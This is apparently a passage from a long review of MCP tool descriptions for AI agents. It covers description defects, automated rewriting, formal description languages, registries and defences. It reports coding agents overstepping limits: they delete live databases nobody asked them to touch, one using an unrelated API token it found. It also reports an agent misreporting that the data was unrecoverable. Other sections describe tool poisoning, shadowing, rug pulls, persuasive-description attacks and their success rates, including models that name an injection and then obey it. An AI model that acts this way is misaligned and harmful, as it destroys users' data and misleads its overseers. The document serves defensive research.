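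Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for a wider range of defects in 10,831 servers collected by late March 2025. The most common defect, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name shared with other tools, such as `read_file`. The description gave a parameter the wrong meaning in 3,449 cases, omitted what the tool returns in 3,093, and omitted side effects in 773.

These counts are hard to turn into rates. The paper describes the 3,449 as servers in one place, which would be almost a third of the total, and as instances in another. GPT-4o mini, a small model, found the defects, and the paper gives no error rate for it. The paper recorded 931 cases of undeclared behaviour and only 572 of declared behaviour that did not exist, while DCIChecker found overclaiming to be the most common problem. Which kind of error is more common therefore seems to depend on the checker,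 the sample or both.

### What providers gain from a good description

When semantic web researchers asked providers for formal descriptions, the first provider to write one gained nothing. A provider that writes a good description of an MCP tool can benefit immediately because agents already read these descriptions.

Wang and colleagues tested this by changing descriptions while leaving the code alone. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that did well or badly on one quality at a time. They gave GPT-4o mini 1,000 requests, ranging from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a full path, and recorded which tools it chose. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that the names could not influence the choice.

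| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the tool's function and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Matches the code | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Covers parameters, results and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Avoids clutter | 10.6% | 9.1% |

A clear statement of function helped most with short, vague requests. Complete information became more important as requests grew more detailed.

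In the second row, the model preferred accurate descriptions, probably because they were specific. It could not see the code, so it could not tell whether a description was accurate. An equally specific false description might have done just as well.

In a second experiment, the researchers took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time on average, with rates from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. Random choice would have given 20%.

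That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because models do not choose at random. A better baseline would have been how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite, which the researchers do not report. They measured only which server the model picked, not whether the task succeeded, and they used one small, old model. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description can make models use it far more often. Some of the 72% may therefore reflect persuasive wording rather than useful information, and a provider can use such wording deliberately.

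### Rewriting descriptions

Several groups have used language models to improve descriptions automatically. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, first scored 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. The figure is so high mainly because their standard expects several sentences, stated limitations and good examples. More tellingly, 56% of the descriptions did not make the tool's purpose clear. Official servers from large companies did no better than those of volunteers. For instance, PayPal's entire description of one tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

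Hasan and colleagues ran the tools as well as reading their descriptions in order to repair them. They gave an agent at least two tasks per tool, one that should succeed and one that should fail, and had a language model write the limitations and examples from the logs. This uncovered facts missing from the original descriptions. For example, a tool for historical share prices returns nothing if the start and end dates are the same, so an agent that wants one day's price has to set the end date a day later.

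They then tested four models on 231 tasks. Every model's success rate rose, by 0.6 to 11.3 percentage points (median 5.85). Three of the models also needed 54% to 102% more steps, while the fourth needed fewer. The new descriptions made results worse in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject. For three of the models, the researchers compared their results with published scores instead of testing the original descriptions themselves, so other differences in the set-up may account for some of the change.

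Shorter descriptions sometimes worked better. GPT-4.1 solved 57.5% of financial tasks with the full new descriptions and 67.5% with only the purpose and usage guidelines. One reason may be that the generated section on limitations included confusing remarks, such as "contradiction requires disambiguation".

Running every tool takes time, and it is risky when a tool takes real actions such as booking hotels. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to rewrite descriptions using only the existing text and schema. The model learned from tools that the researchers had run, then applied the same patterns to tools it had never seen. With the rewritten descriptions, GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of requests that need several calls, up from 33.5%. After each mistake, the test supplied the correct call so that the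 error would not affect later steps.

One of the tools rates how walkable an address is. Its original description was "Get Walk Score", and its developer had copied the text for one parameter from an unrelated film service. The rewriter added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, which is true of any latitude. It also stated that two other parameters accept only the value 1, and that nobody should use the tool for live traffic data. These guesses are plausible, but the rewriter did not check them against the code or test them by calling the tool.

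This kind of repair can therefore make a description more useful but less true. If a hotel's tool is described as offering free cancellation but doesn't, rewriting from the text alone will make the false claim clearer. A developer could catch some of these errors by running DCIChecker after the rewrite and again whenever the code or the description changes. Shi and colleagues recommend that marketplaces require such a check before listing a tool.

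### What a formal language would have changed

Formal descriptions like those in OWL-S would have prevented some of these problems. "Process some data" does not specify an action, whereas a formal description has to use terms from an ontology. Software can also detect when the field for effects is empty. Shared terms, such as one for the arrival date, would make clear what many parameters mean.

A provider who writes a formal annotation still has to choose the right term. A programmer who copies a parameter's text from a film service can copy a formal annotation just as easily. The weather tool that returns exchange rates could have had a valid formula about forecasts, because nothing in OWL-S connected the formula to the program. Formulas also go out of date when the code changes.

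A false formal description could do more harm than a false one in ordinary language. Sirin and colleagues' planner assumed that any effect missing from a description did not occur. A language model trained on text about hotel bookings, however, may infer that a booking could involve a payment even if the description does not mention it.

The main advantage of a formal language is that it makes claims easier to check. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as kinds of network access and ways of handling passwords. It compares the capabilities a skill declares with those its code uses, and counts any that are used but not declared as undisclosed. *SkillConsist* (2026) goes further and records the condition, object and effect of each behaviour, separately for the description and the code. These records resemble the preconditions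 and effects in OWL-S, but a checker produces them instead of the provider.

Getting providers to fill in even a few formal fields remains difficult. MCP has had its four optional hints since a March 2025 revision, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 servers from the official registry, looking for tools that can do something irreversible, such as delete data or move money. It estimates that 70% of these tools have neither a hint that they are destructive nor their own confirmation step, although the uncertainty is wide (43–88%).

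Some hints are also wrong. Among the destructive tools that a simple scan picked out, about 5% lacked a confirmation step and carried a hint that they were harmless. Including the tools that the scan missed, the share is at least 11%. The hints that providers supply often have no effect. Of the 41 agent applications and software kits that Yao and colleagues examined, 39 behaved the same whether or not a tool was marked as destructive.

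Declarations are more useful when the system enforces them. Android, for example, makes apps declare the permissions they need and checks them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that in earlier systems with a fixed list of permissions, including Android and browser extensions, developers consistently asked for more permissions than they needed, rather than leaving some out. That makes sense if an app stops working when it lacks a permission. Agent skills have no fixed list of permissions, and MCP servers usually run with broad access to the user's computer.

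If MCP enforced permissions in this way, the PDF tool could not have uploaded a file without declaring that it uses the network. The fare tool would be harder to restrict, because it has to contact the airline to check a price, and the same permission would let it put the last seat on hold.

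## Tool descriptions written to steer the model

A hostile tool description can contain instructions to the agent as well as false information about the tool. The agent may follow them, because a language model may follow instructions in any text it reads. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

A dishonest provider could give the planners of the 2000s false information but could not give them instructions. If a hotel had falsely declared in OWL-S that its rooms cost nothing, SHOP2 would have treated this as true and might have planned a booking the traveller couldn't afford. But the traveller would still have set the task, and whoever wrote the travel procedure would still have supplied the steps. A request for the traveller's passport number in the text description of the hotel's profile would have had no effect, because no program of the time acted on that field.

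A language model receives the user's request, the application's instructions and the descriptions of all its tools as one text. Many honest descriptions contain instructions the agent should follow, such as a note to check availability before booking, so the agent has to judge which instructions a provider is entitled to give. The protocol offers little help with this, because an MCP description is free text of any length, without security information that software could read (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*).

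### The first disclosure

Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, published the first warning about such descriptions on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes three forms of attack, shown here with travel examples.

| Attack | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | A description contains instructions that serve the attacker | A currency converter's description tells the agent to include private data in its request |
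| Rug pull | A server changes its description after the user has approved it | The converter is harmless for a month before the instruction appears |
| Shadowing | One server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool | The converter's description diverts emails that the agent sends to the hotel |

Shadowing works even if the agent never calls the hostile tool, because the model has already read its description.

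Invariant Labs tried two attacks on Cursor, a popular programming assistant. In the first, the description of a tool that supposedly added two numbers contained an instruction to hand over the user's login keys, and the agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the keys, even when expanded. In the second, the agent had a trusted email tool and a hostile tool from a different server. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The wrong address appeared only in the details of the calls to the trusted tool.

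These were prepared attacks on a single application. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) later reported that shadowing also worked in most tests of Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, three applications for programmers.

### Success rates in 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They wrote 1,348 test cases using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each case added one poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the agent an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model responded by calling one of the server's legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose. They did not count cases in which the model called the poisoned tool itself.

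The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the highest rate. Attacks that altered a detail of a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The models hardly ever recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the hostile text.

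Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their results for reasoning support this. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate from 14% to 42% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen3 models showed similar jumps. The evidence that larger models are easier to attack is weaker. With reasoning on, the rate was 42% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 27% for 14 billion, 59% for 32 billion and 51% for 235 billion.

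The same researchers also took hostile instructions from an older benchmark, which hides them in the results of tool calls, and put them in tool descriptions instead. There they almost never worked. A tool's result is the most recent text the model has read, while its description is one of many and may have nothing to do with the current request. A model's score on one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

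### Success rates in 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, ran the largest recent test in July 2026. They tested 18 models against 45 attacks in eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and also through OpenAI's interface without a framework. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the agents' tools run and set up their own server to receive stolen data.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs, but the models differed enormously.

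| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, so a more capable model is not necessarily easier to attack. Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each company puts into safety training.

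The test counted some attacks as successful even though no data escaped. In 35% of the successful attacks, the agent contacted the researchers' server, and in 12% it also delivered the planted secret. In most of the others, it either made a call meant for the attacker through a dummy tool that could not transmit anything, or only read a file it should have left alone.

A model could also recognise an attack and still comply with it. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs, citing the poisoned description. But in four of the ten runs where an attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, the model called the text a prompt injection and then followed its instructions.

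These rates depend heavily on the test. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's 2026 study. For MCPTox, Wang and colleagues tailored their descriptions to each server's tools and counted any altered call as a success. Shaikh and Montaruli used the same 45 attacks throughout and looked mainly for attempts to steal data. They also did not measure how well the agents handled ordinary tasks, so a model that uses tools badly could appear safe.

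Improvement has been slower in some tests. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that web pages offer to agents. Five attacks that relied on tool descriptions had an average success rate of 39% with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 30% with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two attacks that exploited the protocol instead of the descriptions still worked at least 94% of the time.

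According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool responses succeeded in 2.9% to 3.8% of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, depending on the version of the model. Attacks typed directly into a chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the version called Sol.

Low averages are less reassuring when attackers can choose their texts. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the runs had the same outcome, which suggests a text that works once will usually work again. An attacker can test many versions in private and publish the best one. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, makes a similar point about a test in which 6,000 attempts to trick an agent failed, and he still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage. If those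 attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate would probably be below one in 2,000 (3 ÷ 6,000), but a skilled attacker does not choose at random.

### Winning selection by persuasion

A provider can also influence an agent without hidden instructions, by writing a description that makes its tool sound better than its competitors'. If a traveller's agent picks the hotel service with the most boastful description, the traveller might pay too much, although every call would look normal.

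Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool that differed only in their descriptions. They ran each request twice, swapping the order of the tools. The table shows how many times more often each model correctly used the copy with a sentence added to its description than the other copy.

| Added claim | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model should call this tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
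| This is the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both | 7.5 | 7.8 |

The boast alone worked better than the command alone, so a filter that removed every instruction would leave much of the effect in place. Combining several kinds of edit raised the ratio to more than 11 for both models. GPT-4.1 also chose tools more often when they were described as actively maintained or connected to a famous company, while famous names had little effect on Qwen's choices.

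*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for persuasive wording. Its program rewrites a tool's name and description, checks how often an agent picks the tool, and uses the result to revise them, up to ten times. A provider could do the same with its own usage statistics. The researchers tested the program on ten tasks, such as weather forecasting, with five competing real APIs for each. They also tested a defence in which the agent's model first paraphrases every description in neutral language. The table shows how often four of the six models tested chose the promoted tool.

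| Model | Original text | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | ToolTweak adapted to the paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 34% |

Paraphrasing worked much better against a fixed boast added to the description than against ToolTweak. With the boast, it cut the rate at which Grok selected the tool from 89% to 23%, close to chance. It probably did less against ToolTweak because it left the tools' names unchanged and because ToolTweak can put its bias into what look like factual statements. A filter for unnatural text failed because the manipulated descriptions read at least as smoothly as the originals.

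Persuasive wording seems to matter less in ordinary catalogues. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that promotional language had little consistent influence on which tool a model chose, and that the best predictor was how closely a description matched the request. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other two studies, because existing descriptions may contain few boasts as blunt as those the researchers added. The finding also fits the earlier experiment in which a server with a rewritten description was chosen 72% of the time, since clearer descriptions are easier to match to a request.

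A tool's parameters can matter even more than its description. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in August and September 2026. They changed one part of a tool at a time and fitted the models' choices to this formula:

```
P(tool i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
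```

Here *x* is 1 for tools with one version of the part and 0 for tools with the other, β measures the preference between the versions, and γ measures the effect of a tool's place in the list. Among the clear effects, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. With position effects set aside, these values correspond to picking the favoured of two tools about 98% and 81% of the time, respectively.

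For example, when an email tool called its address field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose it only 1% to 10% of the time, perhaps because the name suggests an account number. A tool with a field called `receiver` remained competitive. Paraphrasing field names is harder because the server requires the original names, so the agent's software would have to translate every call.

The order in which tools are listed can also determine which one a model uses. When Faghih and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 two tools with identical descriptions, it correctly used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. Software that always lists tools in the same order may therefore unintentionally favour one provider.

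### Who vouches for a tool

The official MCP registry is still in preview and is backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it stores information about each server and a pointer to its code or address. It mainly supplies these listings to marketplaces, which can add ratings or checks before agents' software uses them.

Publishers have to prove that they control a GitHub account or a web domain, which determines the server's name. Hotel GreatH could list `com.greath/reservations` after adding a record to its domain's settings or placing a file on its website. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to authentication, only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name, so an ordinary member cannot overwrite its listings.

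These checks prove that the publisher controlled the account or domain at the time. They prevent a stranger from publishing under the hotel's domain, but not from registering a similar domain and listing a server under it. They also don't prove that the hotel is honest, that its code matches its descriptions or that nobody has stolen its account.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry leave security scanning to marketplaces and the sites that host the code. In their moderation policy, they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove malware, illegal content, spam and broken servers when they learn of them, but not servers with security flaws. They count a description full of marketing copy for an unrelated program as spam, but they have few people to look for such cases.

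According to a Model Context Protocol FAQ, nobody can change the registry's information about a version once it is published. But agents get tool descriptions from the running server, so a hotel that runs its own server can change its descriptions at any time without publishing a new version.

Signing the tool definitions themselves would help protect them from tampering by outsiders. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this and cite the ETDI proposal, which combines signed definitions with access rules. As with UDDI's signatures, a dishonest provider could still sign a hostile description.

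The registry does not accept servers that only a limited group can reach, and advises their owners to run private registries. In a private registry, a company can have its staff review each server before employees' agents may use it. Such a registry resembles the curated catalogues of the life sciences, and somebody has to pay for the reviews.

### Review in app stores

Stores for language model apps show how hard it is to review a large catalogue. These apps combine a general model with a developer's instructions and sometimes with files or outside services. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 apps from six stores, including OpenAI's GPT Store, over five months. They judged that 15,146 had misleading descriptions, 1,366 collected sensitive personal data in violation of their privacy policies, and 616 could help with tasks such as phishing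 or writing malware.

The researchers found misleading descriptions in about 2% of the apps, but the true share may be much higher. They compared descriptions with developers' instructions, which they could obtain for only 57,317 apps. If all the misleading descriptions were in this group, they would make up 26% of it.

Several of the stores had rules and said they enforced them. During the study, 5,462 apps disappeared, but Hou and colleagues attribute only 132 of the removals to likely violations. They blame the scale of the stores, since the GPT Store alone had more than three million apps, and note that two of the six stores had no usage guidelines for developers. An MCP marketplace has an additional problem, because a server may run on its provider's computers, where reviewers cannot inspect the code.

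### Approval by the user

Many applications ask the user for approval before an agent runs a tool. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the risk of changed tool descriptions to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit, the maintainers replied that this approval is the proper protection.

Review works only if the user can see the relevant details. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* found that every application tested except Cline shortened the details of calls by default. A traveller who sees "Send email to hotel?" may approve it without seeing that the address is wrong. Even a complete display of the call would not show that an unrelated currency converter had influenced it. Frequent prompts also take time, and users may start to approve them without reading them.

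### Measured defences

Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the code of the frameworks in their study and found none that deliberately checks descriptions. Nine of the twelve set-ups had almost the same overall success rate, between 23% and 26%. So for now, protection depends mostly on the choice of model.

The most direct remedy would be to separate data from instructions, so that the model could use text from a server without following orders in it. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest a field that marks each text as one or the other, but they did not test this. The attacker would fill in the field, and the model would still have to obey the label. Developers can also add warnings to the prompt, but their effect is unpredictable. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same prompt-based defence had opposite effects on different models. A detector called MindGuard instead measures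 the model's internal attention to each part of the text, and 94% to 99% of its alarms were correct. Companies that use a model through a provider's API can't run MindGuard because they have no access to the model's internals.

Scanning the text is easier. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions ten days after the first disclosure. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of the nine were flagged for referring to another tool on the same server, as good documentation often does. In the attacks it missed, the instructions were either outside the description or not phrased as obvious commands.

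A false alarm rate of 7.2% is tolerable for someone who installs 20 tools and has to review one or two false alarms, but it is a bigger problem for a marketplace. If one description in 1,000 were hostile (an invented figure), the scanner would raise about 160 false alarms for every attack it caught (0.072 × 999 ÷ 0.44).

Pinning protects against later changes. The agent's software stores a hash, a short code computed from the approved description, and raises an alarm if the description no longer produces the same code. This takes little computation and reliably detects any change to the text, but somebody has to review every legitimate correction as well. Pinning also doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start, or against new code behind an unchanged description. Users can also pin the code of software they run themselves. According to a Model Context Protocol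 guide, a listing can identify a packaged program by its digest, which is a hash of its contents.

Denying the currency converter permission to read files or send emails does not stop shadowing, because the agent uses the trusted email tool, which needs those permissions. The software would instead have to control how data moves between servers, for example by keeping a passport number in the traveller's files out of an email. Researchers have studied such controls, but Shaikh and Montaruli knew of none built for MCP.

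Two accidental restrictions in their experiment suggest how stricter software could limit attacks. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks, rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool and helped reduce the success rate to 16.6%. This rule could also block many legitimate tools, since servers often use the same names for them. Li and colleagues counted 169 tools called `send_email`. In AG2, another framework, attacks succeeded only 4.6% of the time because it rarely completed the outgoing calls they needed. AG2 may also have failed to complete legitimate calls, but the researchers did not measure this.

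In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published guidance on detecting, containing and preventing attacks through MCP tools. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026), Microsoft's main concern is that a poisoned description can make a company's agent leak data through calls the company has approved.

### A fixed set of tools

Some developers reply that these attacks require a hostile server, which a careful user would not install. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers like any other outside API, though it agreed to explain the risk more clearly.

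This is a reasonable position for many companies. Most agents already work with a fixed set of tools, as Polleres and colleagues observed. A company that chooses ten tools from known suppliers, reads their descriptions and pins them removes most opportunities for tool poisoning. Boastful descriptions also become harmless if the agent has only one tool for each job.

Someone still has to do the vetting and repeat it after each update. The approach also doesn't cover instructions in the data that trusted tools return. For example, a vetted hotel service may return guests' reviews, which anyone can write.

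Restricting agents to a vetted list also means abandoning the semantic web researchers' hope that agents would use services nobody had selected for them. Such a list resembles the semi-closed networks in which Bachlechner and colleagues thought full automation was possible. If a small guesthouse in Vienna offers its own MCP server, the traveller's agent will not consider the guesthouse until somebody has reviewed the server, even if the guesthouse is cheaper than every hotel on the list and describes its rooms honestly.

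## Calls that cannot be taken back

Even a company that vets all its agent's tools has to worry about what the agent does with them. Looking up the wrong hotel wastes a few seconds, but if the agent deletes a database or buys a non-refundable ticket, somebody has to repair the damage, which is sometimes impossible.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Most such incidents are known only from the customer's side, but Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

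The two accounts agree on the main events:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that its login details did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage.
3. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found an API token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
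4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API. The volume held the live data.
5. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. The backups attached to the volume disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

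The agent wrote its own request instead of using an MCP tool, and `volumeDelete` did what its name suggests, so a misleading description was not the problem. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but the agent apparently never read it.

The permissions were far too broad, since a token for managing domains gave access to everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied that it did, including some for a single project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Those tokens do not seem to limit what a program can do within that project or environment, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have allowed the deletion.

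The model deleted the volume although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands in Git, a version control program, unless the user requested them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, but the rule's purpose clearly applied. Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the reply as a confession. The model wrote it afterward, so it is weak evidence of why the model deleted the volume.

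Railway's dashboard already let people undo the same deletion for 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway has since added the delay to the API. The delay protects customers regardless of why the agent deleted the data, but it works only because Railway controls the data and can keep a copy.

### Copies that were not copies

An earlier case involved Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for customers. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but he wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked after all. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

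Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, 2026). In September, a developer asked Claude Code to test some repairs on a copy of a project without touching the original. The copy contained 614 folders that were links to the original files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent followed these links while clearing the copy and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. That story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

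In most of these cases, the agent seems to have assumed it was working on something disposable. A tool's description could not have shown whether it was, because the same command is harmless in a test environment and disastrous in a live one. The agent needed information about what the particular volume or folder contained.

### Sagas and compensation handlers

A database can prevent half-finished work by grouping steps into a transaction. If one step fails, the database undoes the others. It can do this because it controls all the data and hides the changes until the transaction is complete. An airline and a hotel have separate databases, and neither company wants to lock its seats or rooms while it waits for the other.

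In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for transactions that take too long to run as a unit. A saga consists of smaller transactions that take effect one by one. Each has a compensation, an action that can make up for it later. If the third transaction fails, the software compensates for the second and then the first.

The flow language BPEL applied this idea to calls between businesses. An engineer could attach a compensation handler to each part of a process. For the Vienna trip, a shortened process might look like this:

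```xml
<sequence>
  <scope name="Flight">
    <compensationHandler>
      <invoke operation="cancelSeat"/>
    </compensationHandler>
    <invoke operation="buySeat"/>
  </scope>
  <scope name="Hotel">
    <compensationHandler>
      <invoke operation="cancelRoom"/>
    </compensationHandler>
    <invoke operation="makeReservation"/>
  </scope>
</sequence>
```

A handler becomes available only when its part of the process has succeeded. By default, BPEL runs the available handlers in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if the agency had also booked an airport transfer for the flight, it would cancel the transfer first.

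Suppose that the flight costs 180 euros, the airline charges 60 euros to cancel it, and the hotel turns out to be full.

| Event | Flight | Room | Traveller's net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not booked | Not booked | €0 |
| `buySeat` succeeds | Booked | Not booked | €180 |
| `makeReservation` fails | Booked | Not booked | €180 |
| `cancelSeat` succeeds | Cancelled | Not booked | €60 |

A rollback would have returned the traveller to the first row, but compensation leaves the traveller 60 euros poorer and without a trip. It also cannot undo other people's reactions. If the traveller had booked the last seat, another passenger may have bought a more expensive ticket elsewhere in the meantime.

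The compensation is also a new call that can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensation needs its own permissions and may depend on other steps. An airline might accept cancellations only by phone, or refuse them on the day of departure.

Before the process ran, an engineer had to find the operation that cancels a seat, pass it the right booking number and decide whether cancelling was sensible, since the traveller might prefer another hotel to a 60-euro fee. The engineer also had to choose the order of the steps. If the hotel allows free cancellation, the agency should reserve the room first. With invented figures, if one hotel reservation in 20 fails, buying the flight first costs an average of three euros per trip in cancellation fees (0.05 × 60).

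SagaLLM, a framework from 2025, gives part of this work to a language model, which finds the compensation for each tool and the inputs that compensation needs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may invent the compensation or its inputs. But a model can also read cancellation terms that nobody programmed in advance, and it can look for another hotel before cancelling anything.

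### When the reply gets lost

So far, the agency has known which steps succeeded. But if the connection breaks after the hotel receives a reservation request, the agent may not be able to tell whether the room is booked.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways an agent's calls can leave the outside world in an inconsistent state. The first three begin with an unknown outcome. The examples here are adapted to travel.

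| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A payment gets no reply, so the agent pays again |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unanswered reservation succeeded and declares the trip complete |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent claims a refund for a payment that never went through |
| Residue | The agent abandons the trip, but a non-refundable flight remains |
| Premature effect | The agent announces a business trip that a manager then rejects |
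| Contaminated speculation | The agent sends friends the address of a provisional hotel, then releases the room |
| Conflicting effects | Two family members' agents change the same booking, and the result depends on which finishes last |
| Phantom compensation | A friend buys a matching ticket, and the agent then cancels the trip |

The list leaves out bad decisions, such as booking the wrong city, so it does not cover the deletion at PocketOS.

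When the outcome of a call is unknown, every way of finishing the task is risky. The agent may book twice if it tries again, or have no room if it carries on. If it cancels, it may cancel something that does not exist, and if it gives up without cancelling, it may leave a charge on the card. Waiting is safe but does not finish the task. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software on the agent's side can remove this dilemma in general, because the provider holds the missing information. The databases in a classical distributed transaction run a protocol that eventually settles the outcome, but a hotel that offers a tool has not agreed to one.

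A common remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the caller attaches to a request. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The hotel stores the key with the result of the first request and returns that result if it receives the key again.

| Event | Without a key | With key K71 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a room for 4 October | The hotel books room 12 and charges the card | The hotel books room 12, charges the card and stores K71 |
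| The connection breaks | The agent receives no reply | The agent receives no reply |
| The agent repeats the request | The hotel books room 14 and charges the card again | The hotel finds K71 and returns the confirmation for room 12 |

The hotel can't reject every identical request, because a family may want two identical rooms. The key shows whether the agent is repeating an old request or making a new one, so it has to stay the same when the agent retries. Ordinary software should create and store the key, because a language model might invent a new one or choose a different room the second time.

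The hotel also has to store the key and make the booking in one transaction. If its system crashed after charging the card but before saving K71, the retry would charge the card again. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* stresses that a caller cannot make up for this by keeping its own records.

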